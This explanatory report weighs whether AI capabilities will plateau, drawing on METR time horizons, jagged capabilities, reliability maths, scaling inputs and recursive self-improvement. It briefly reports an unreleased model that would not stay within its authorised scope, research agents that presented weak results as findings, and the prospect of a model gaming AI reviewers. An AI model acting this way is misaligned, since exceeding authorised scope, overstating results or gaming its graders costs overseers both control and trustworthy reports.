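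The evidence for this date is thin. The date relies partly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and on the claim that the same pattern will extend to physical work. But robots have to deal with wear, breakages and people who get in the way. Jones offers the slow progress of self-driving cars as a warning.

If capable robots arrived, manufacturing them would probably not delay their effects for very long. Factories making ten million robots a year would need sixteen years to build one for each of the roughly 160 million American workers. A robot that ran day and night could work about four times as many hours a week as a person, which would cut the time needed to match the workforce to four years.

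Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but accepts that other weak links, such as energy, would remain. σ would still determine how much those limited output. If energy made up 5 percent of costs and its supply could not grow, robots that did everything else for free would raise output only 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, and retraining workers would not raise it further. Robots could build power stations, so energy would be a temporary limit, but they could not make more land, which Conversable Economist lists among the limits that AI will not remove.

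## Superhuman tools and unreliable general agents

Growth models with essential human tasks assume that machines will go on doing some work badly. The AI systems of 2026 give this assumption some support, since they can prove theorems and write large programs but still fail at parts of ordinary jobs. If this unevenness lasts, the result is the world of mature tools, in which AI is used everywhere and people still do the work it cannot. If the unevenness is temporary, the tasks machines do badly might delay a decisive transition by no more than a few years.

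### The jagged frontier

Jagged capability means superhuman performance on some tasks and failure on others that humans find easy. The phrase goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave realistic business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25 percent faster and gave answers that graders rated about 40 percent better. On another exercise, which combined spreadsheet figures with interview notes, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

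GPT-4 and its particular failures are long out of date. The lasting lesson is that people could not tell which tasks it would get wrong from how hard the tasks seemed to them. More recent systems have different weaknesses. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

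If AI capabilities stayed jagged, a mathematician might submit a conjecture in the morning and have a computer-verified proof by lunch. A drug company could get the structure of any protein it asked for. But the company could not leave an AI to run a clinical trial unsupervised for a year, because the AI would eventually miss something that any competent manager would notice. People would spend their working days choosing problems, supplying background, checking results and dealing with other people. Malicious people could still use these tools to do great harm.

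In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam predicts superhuman AI in formal mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can practise as freely as chess programs do. He does not think this will bring superhuman judgement in other fields.

### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of superhuman AI without a single general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers can automate each of the many research and engineering tasks involved in building AI, such as preparing data, designing models and testing them. Each automated task is a service, a system that does a bounded job with limited time and resources and then stops. These services help developers build further services faster, first for AI research and then for medicine,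 law or engineering. Capabilities can therefore improve recursively, as in Good's argument, without any one machine redesigning itself.

To plan a railway, for example, a city might use one service to suggest routes, another to estimate the costs and a third to look for faults in both. Officials would choose between the results. The combination could outdo any human planning office, although no service would have goals beyond its own task. Drexler accepted that people could also build general agents, but claimed that they would not need to.

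The usual objection is that people would want general agents anyway, because they would be cheaper or more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that acts on its own is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step, and a system that chooses its own experiments learns more than one that takes whatever data people give it. Separate services also lose information at every handover. If the railway's route service avoids a valley but doesn't pass the reason to the cost service, a person has to supply it.

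Developments since 2019 mostly favour the objection. Companies have built general language models and turned them into agents, and a single model now drafts contracts and debugs software. Drexler's picture better fits how people use these models, which is largely for bounded jobs. OpenAI says that agents in its own research took on longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026 but still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

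Even if Drexler was right about the form AI takes, his model does not describe a plateau. Services that covered every task, including management, would remove the need for human workers as surely as one general agent would. In a lasting world of mature tools, his model would be only partly realized, with excellent services in some fields and no reliable ones in others.

### Why reliability falls with length

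METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The paper also found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for a single step.

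A simple model explains why that would happen. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of failure per minute. The longest task it completes with probability p is −ln(p)/λ, so compared with the 50 percent horizon,

T(p) / T(50%) = ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for AI agents in 2025 and compared it to radioactive decay. The table applies it to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, roughly the most that METR's tests could measure in the spring of 2026.

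| Success rate required | Share of the 50 percent horizon | Longest task, if the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80 percent | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90 percent | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99 percent | 0.015 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

An agent that can complete two-day tasks half the time is therefore 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes the same complaint, saying that a graph of 50 percent success does not address reliability at all.

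This barrier is temporary, though. To complete a 40-hour week of work 99 percent of the time, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks. That is seven or eight doublings from 16 hours, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling every four months. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes would also do better than the model predicts, since most mistakes at work can be corrected.

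### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50 and 80 percent

Real results fit the simple model badly. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant chance of failure would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, Opus 4.5 therefore failed about 20 percent of the time, roughly three times the 6 percent that the simple model predicts.

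One explanation for the gap is that a model's abilities are jagged, so it fails at some tasks for reasons other than their length. Suppose Opus 4.5 could never do about one task in six, however short, and failed at the rest at a constant rate of 0.18 percent a minute. This would reproduce both of METR's figures, but it would also cap success at 84 percent, so no task would be short enough for 99 percent reliability. That version is too crude, since the best models had almost perfect scores on the very shortest tasks, but the share of impossible tasks could grow with length.

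Measurement error may also explain much of the gap. According to Aigazine, the 95 percent confidence interval for the longer figure ran from just under 2 hours to over 20. If the true 50 percent horizon were at the bottom of that range, the predicted 80 percent horizon would be below 39 minutes, which is not far from 27. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also estimates both horizons from a fitted curve. It has since expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026), so later figures are not directly comparable.

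The gap shows that a system's 50 percent horizon is not enough to work out its reliability. More hopefully, it also suggests that the system will sometimes succeed at much longer tasks. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two measured points, gives about a 20 percent chance of success on a task ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, compared with 0.1 percent if the chance of failure were constant throughout the task. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can run fifty attempts and keep the one that works, but a hospital gets only one attempt per patient. The same system can therefore produce superhuman proofs and be unfit to run a ward.

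### Research agents on real questions

The strongest evidence of jaggedness in 2026 comes from AI research, where developers have the most reason to remove it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for computing and access to the open web, where the answers had not been published. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

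The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

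Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, took part in the study and have a public stake in its result. But a second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

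METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it added tasks that require judgement. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, in the same update, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take people about a working week.

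### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete its researchers' real tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. In September 2026, Naam initially read the figures as showing that agents succeeded without help on only 86 percent of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He estimated that over the first seven months of the year, agents had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and that July was much like the whole period. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours.

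Two months later OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He found a horizon of about 9 minutes in similar data from Google. He concluded that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving.

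His case on the first point is good. As Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, METR scores its tasks automatically, and few of them penalize mistakes or require working with anyone else. The human completion times also come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would explain part of the gap between three hours and 15 minutes.

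The second point depends on which success rate is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the chance of failure per minute is constant within each group, the horizon grew about 1.9 times in those seven months for both groups. At the pace of METR's benchmark, where the horizon doubles about every four months, it would have grown about 3.4 times. Performance on real work improved, but more slowly than on the benchmark.

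In OpenAI's figures, as in Claude Opus 4.5's, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of work, an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of 16-minute tasks would succeed on 8 percent of three-hour tasks, rather than the observed 46 percent. Differences between kinds of work are probably part of the reason. Success was 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent for launching it, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Selection may matter too, because researchers can keep back long tasks they expect an agent to spoil. "Success" can also overstate the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions apparently finished assignments with mistakes that took people substantial work to correct.

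### Gaps that closed quickly

Sceptics have often named a task that machines could not do shortly before machines learned to do it. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests around such tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but the best AI system scored 0.5 percent at the release. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 percent by 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the foundation's standard software around the model. In less than six months, AI systems had closed most of a gap that experts had chosen for its difficulty.

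The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. That score is not comparable with the earlier ones, but it suggests that some of the remaining weakness lay in the software around the model, which engineers can change quickly.

Models have become more reliable as well as able to complete longer tasks. METR's 80 percent horizons rose from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about three hours for Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The change in the task set makes the size of the increase uncertain, but an error large enough to cancel it is unlikely.

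A jagged plateau therefore requires some failures to persist even when companies try hard to fix them, so a list of current failures is not enough to support the idea. Games are a weak test of this persistence because they give players clear feedback and developers can practise on similar games. Four other obstacles look harder to overcome.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can score the attempts. No program can reliably score the choice of a research topic, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this limit will remain after AI research is automated, because systems need practice to become good at most things and the data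 for that practice often does not exist. The paper adds that simulations cannot replace this data, partly because an automated researcher cannot judge success at a task it does not yet understand.

That is a serious argument, but judgement may be less mysterious than it implies. People learn judgement from teachers, colleagues' criticism and a fairly small number of their own failures. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study could already identify many of the flaws in the agents' papers. If such reviews are reliable enough, developers can train models on them, although a model might then learn to earn better reviews without doing better research.

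AI has sped up research under human direction despite its weak judgement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant, so AI tools may help people fix the tools' own weaknesses.

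A larger version of the Kirgis experiment could test whether this gap is closing. Independent experts would grade, say, fifty agent papers mixed with human papers on the same questions, without knowing which were which. If they rated the two groups about equally, that would show the gap closing. A single accepted paper would be weak evidence, because a company can submit a hundred and announce only the one that was accepted.

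### Learning on the job

A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release. It can keep notes and reread them, but it does not gain skill from a year in an office as a person does. Naam counts this among the main weaknesses of even the strongest systems, along with their need for far more training data than people need. The inability to learn from experience matters most in jobs where the goal changes along the way. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that people in real workplaces are sometimes unsure which task needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

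Better notes might be enough, since a model can now read far more text at once than a person can remember. But the Kirgis agents drifted away from explicit written rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, which suggests that having a written instruction is different from having learned it.

A fair test would compare two copies of one model in the same job, one with six months' experience there and one with only the firm's documents. If the experienced copy improved as much as a human recruit does in that time, the gap would be nearly closed. Researchers have begun rougher trials. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. If they traded profitably for a year without a person having to rescue the business, that would be strong evidence of reliability.

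This gap could close suddenly, because a company could copy a lesson from one agent to all the others overnight. When a human employee learns something, the others still have to be taught.

### Physical skill

Robots learn more slowly than software because each attempt takes real time and can break something. Simulation helps them learn to walk, but it helps less with handling wet cloth, old wiring or a frightened patient, where small errors in the simulation can ruin the result. These problems give reason to expect delay but don't guarantee it. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities after a long and expensive effort, so robots can gain physical skills one at a time even if they never gain a general one.

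Demonstration videos are poor evidence of progress, since a company can film until the robot succeeds. Better evidence would be a published count of how often people had to step in while robots worked for months in unfamiliar buildings. If one type of robot could rewire houses, clean them and care for a resident, with about as many accidents as people have, this gap would mostly close.

### The cost of checking

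Even a fairly reliable agent saves little work if someone has to check everything it does. Suppose checking takes a share c of the time a person would need to do the task alone, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The human time per task, as a share of the original, is

c + (1 − p).

At OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, people still do 84 percent of the work if checking takes 30 percent of the original time. If a program does most of the checking and cuts that time to 5 percent, they do 59 percent. If the agent instead succeeds 99 percent of the time but people go on spending 30 percent of the original time on checking, they do 31 percent of the work, nearly all of it checking, so their output can only about triple.

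Employers could avoid having people check all of an agent's work in two ways. They could have other AI systems check it, which works only if those systems don't miss the same errors. Or they could inspect a sample, as factories do, but then they need to know the agent's failure rate, which takes many tasks to measure. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in a hundred tasks, an employer needs to see about 300 tasks in a row without a failure, and for once in ten thousand, about 30,000. If each task would take a person a week, even the smaller trial contains about six years of human work, and every new version of the model may need another trial.

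The clearest sign that this gap is closing would be people checking a smaller share of AI work in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, without the number of mistakes rising. Insurers would probably notice early. An insurer that charged the same premium for an unsupervised agent as for a qualified professional would be risking its own money on the agent's reliability.

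## What could make AI capabilities stall

Weak judgement, clumsy robots and the effort of checking AI output would last much longer if the best AI systems stopped improving. There is no sign of that in the record up to late 2026, but progress has depended on inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent pace. Nobody knows whether progress will slow when growth in those inputs does, or whether AI systems will by then be good enough at research to sustain it.

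### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these scores for leading models:

| Model | Released | ECI | Points a year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
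| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

Comparing single models exaggerates small differences, but Epoch's trend line for the best score has also risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has no natural unit, so a 15-point gain today may represent a larger or smaller gain in useful work than it did in 2023.

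METR's time horizons also rose quickly, until its tests became too easy to measure them reliably. In METR's January 2026 results, the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. Above it, a stall would have looked much like rapid growth on METR's chart. The horizons also depend on the statistical method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data and finds that an alternative statistical model predicts success better than the standard one.

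These measures show no general stall. Even on OpenAI's own research tasks, where progress was slower than on METR's benchmark, the success rate clearly rose during 2026.

Some work did stop in 2026, but for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such pauses can flatten a chart of capabilities for a few months, but they happen because a company has built systems more powerful than it can safely control, not because it has reached a technical limit.

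### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Growth towards a ceiling often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the one for adoption, and the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They used 15 leading models, the last released by OpenAI in November 2025. Their sigmoid reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025.

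A sigmoid's inflection point is at half its ceiling. The best models of June 2025 had time horizons of under two hours on METR's original tasks, so the fitted ceiling was under four hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes that November, with a wide margin of error, and put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more the next spring. Even allowing for METR's change of tasks, the fitted ceiling was almost certainly too low.

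Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies two sigmoids. One represents the underlying language model, and the other represents its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train intensively in 2024. The inflection points fall in November 2024 and June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then level off. Each component can at most double after its inflection point, so the model allows less than a fourfold increase in the horizon after June 2026. If the best horizon in June was 16 hours, the ceiling is below 64 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week would be below that ceiling, so the data do not yet rule out this model.

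The fit depends heavily on how error is measured. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple sigmoid to horizons in minutes, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, largely determine the curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair because METR was minimising a different error.

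A deeper problem would remain with any fitting method. The sigmoid has the same formula as the logistic curve for adoption, with the horizon h in place of the share of firms, K as the ceiling, r as the early growth rate and m as the date of the inflection point. While h is far below K, the formula is almost exactly

h(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt).

Early data can be used to estimate a sigmoid's growth rate r and the product K e^(−rm), but not its ceiling K or inflection point m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time leaves the early curve unchanged. At a tenth of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only 10 percent below the exponential, a gap well within METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5. The sigmoid doesn't fall to half the exponential's value until it reaches half its ceiling.

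The same calculation should also worry anyone who expects exponential growth to continue, because if horizons double every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the inflection point by only about 40 months. Ge and colleagues present a plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve. In their model, growth continues as long as new breakthroughs take over from old ones, so a forecast depends on what might stop new breakthroughs from doing so.

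### Smaller returns to larger training runs

Larger training runs have improved AI predictably, but each further improvement of the same size costs a multiple of the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used) adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers relied on compute alone, they would have to follow a $1 billion run with a $10 billion run to gain 15 points, or a $100 billion run to gain 30.

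Developers have kept up a steady pace because three things grew at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of performance. Multiplied together, these rates give about 11-fold growth a year, which implies a gain of nearly 16 ECI points a year, close to the actual trend.

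The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would happen if some of this growth stopped.

| What keeps growing | Combined yearly growth | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 11 times | 16 |
| Hardware and algorithms only | 4.5 times | 10 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 7 |
| Only algorithmic gains that do not need larger scale | 1.09 times | 0.6 |

The last row would effectively be a plateau. It is based on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses as one of four estimates of efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. The rest came from methods whose advantage grows with larger training runs. If future gains depend on scale in the same way, freezing the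 size of training runs would also stop most algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed hardware, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit it. The dispute matters for plateaus because the two answers differ by more than a factor of ten. Settling it would require measuring efficiency gains at several fixed scales.

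### Shortage of data

Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of human text, and developers have been using this text faster than people write it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

Developers have partly avoided this problem by using more compute to produce better data. A model can try a problem many times, keep the answers that pass a check and train on those, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Genewein and colleagues say that over roughly the past year, later training stages like this have begun to use as much compute as the initial text prediction, or more. ECI scores kept rising during that shift, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress so far.

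This solution works best where a program can check the answer, so a data shortage would probably slow progress in judgement and practical skill first, while mathematics and coding kept improving. A shortage could also slow progress that appears to come from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really better data, and some of those gains, such as filtering out poor web pages, can happen only once. New training methods that let models learn more from each example would overcome the shortage. People learn from far less text than models do, which suggests that such methods are possible.

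### Chips, electricity and money

AI spending has to slow eventually, because it has been growing much faster than the economy. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment that year, 77 percent more than in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. If the total kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would exceed US GDP by about 2033.

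Electricity supply is a similar limit. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, used about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site's power use grew 2.5-fold each year for five years, it would need over 90 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of average American electricity use. Companies can spread work over several sites, but they still have to obtain the power. Larger clusters also lose efficiency when chips spend more time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

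Local opposition to data centres adds delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years. But that three-year total is only about an eighth of what four companies planned to invest in 2026.

None of these limits would necessarily stop progress abruptly. Better chips and algorithms would still raise capabilities after spending levelled off, unless nearly all algorithmic gains depend on scale. AI could also pay for its own expansion by making the economy grow faster, but bottlenecks and slow adoption make that hard to do quickly.

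### How a financial reversal could stop progress

Spending could also fall long before it reached a physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their work largely with outside investment rather than revenue. Their budgets therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn later. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That valuation makes sense only if OpenAI's profits become enormous.

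Suppose investors expect a company with $100 billion in annual revenue to triple it within a year, roughly the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for AI companies. If revenue grows by 50 percent instead, the company earns $150 billion, half of what they expected. Investors could then refuse to pay for a training run ten times as large as the last, even though 50 percent is very fast growth for a business that large and its models may have improved as planned.

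Debt makes a reversal worse because payments are due whether or not customers arrive. For example, a data-centre operator might borrow $10 billion at 8 percent to buy chips that last five years. It would owe $0.8 billion in interest in the first year and spend $2 billion a year replacing the chips, so it would need $2.8 billion before paying for power or staff. If the price of computing halved, the operator might go bankrupt even though all its chips still worked. Lenders would then become wary of similar companies, chip makers would lose orders, and AI developers would have to cancel their largest projects.

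Slow diffusion makes a fall in AI investment more likely. If hospitals and manufacturers need twenty years to reorganise around AI, most of the profits may arrive long after investors wanted their money back. Capabilities could then stall because adoption was slow, even though the technology could still improve.

A financial reversal is a good explanation for a stall of several years but a poor one for a stall of a century. The chips and models would survive, and bankrupt owners would sell computing power cheaply. Companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, could continue developing AI at a slower pace. If larger training runs still brought large benefits, investors would eventually return.

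### A missing idea

AI capabilities could stall if current methods lack something that more spending can't provide. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's standard approach is not enough for human-level AGI. They list several abilities that researchers are trying to add, including learning continuously after release, handling unlimited context and making sound decisions in changing situations. Adding these may only require ordinary extensions of current methods, or it may require a new kind of system.

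The most far-reaching version of this worry is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from report coauthor Alexander Lerchner. AI systems learn concepts such as force and causality from people who have already put them into words, so they might recombine human concepts very well without forming new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on texts written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reach general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

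The example is weaker than it looks, because no person in 1600 could have reached relativity alone either. It took generations of people inventing mathematics, building instruments and correcting one another, and a fair test would give AI systems the same chance to experiment. But recent successes do not refute the hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated proofs and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, both of which a system could produce using concepts people already had.

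AI capabilities could stall because further progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet. This cause is the most likely to produce a long plateau, because nobody can predict when someone will find the idea. It is also the hardest to establish in advance, because researchers only know that an idea was missing after someone finds it. More researchers would help, as would AI systems that could test many more ideas and recognise the good ones.

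### When AI research can sustain its own acceleration

These causes would matter less if AI could speed up its own development enough to make up for them. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to the research effort that produces still better algorithms. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. With no growth in computing hardware or human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if each round enables more research than the next round requires. If it enables exactly as much, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it enables less, progress slows.

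In simplified notation, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive is

r × u × c > 1.

- c is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- r is the percentage gain in efficiency that 1 percent more research effort eventually brings. They estimate it at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.

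With these values, u must exceed about 0.15, so each ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. At exactly 15 percent, doubling efficiency would add 4.5 points, which would roughly double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

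The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and engineering is only part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain its own acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

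They also explain how it could weaken again. AI might not help with choosing research directions, so people would become the bottleneck. Experiments also need computing power. They cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips. AI might also improve only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles. The result would be a "growth spurt" that ends when the other step accounts for most of the compute.

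Tadepalli divides the condition into two parts, both of which must hold. His model treats AI research as a set of tasks, each of them essential. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on them. In symbols,

efficiency growth / research growth > 1, and

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × research growth) > 1,

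where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit everything. With unlimited computing, the most that research output can rise is

(1 / (1 − a))^(1/(1−σ)),

where a is the share of tasks AI can do and all the researchers move to the rest. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises output at most about 6 times, and automating 90 percent about 370 times. At the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy, the 90 percent figure falls to about 27. If only capability improves, the opposite problem appears. A fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of automated research never grows.

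Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 and the capability ratio at 3.45. He calculates capability from METR's time horizons and task lengths. Horizons grew more slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks, by a factor of about 1.9 in seven months. That rate would lower the capability ratio to about 2, still well above the threshold.

The efficiency ratio is much less certain. The four estimates behind it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would give ratios from about 0.1 to 1.4. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, so he warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove more of the uncertainty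 than learning all the other inputs combined.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been recently, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if past trends in automation continued. The loop could become strong enough later even if it is too weak today. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which may be the tightest limit, so it probably somewhat overstates how easily acceleration could become self-sustaining.

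Capabilities have risen steadily for years even though the condition was not met, because companies kept adding chips and researchers. Failing the condition would therefore not cause a stall by itself. A long plateau would occur only if the loop were still too weak after those additions slowed down.

### Where a stall could fall

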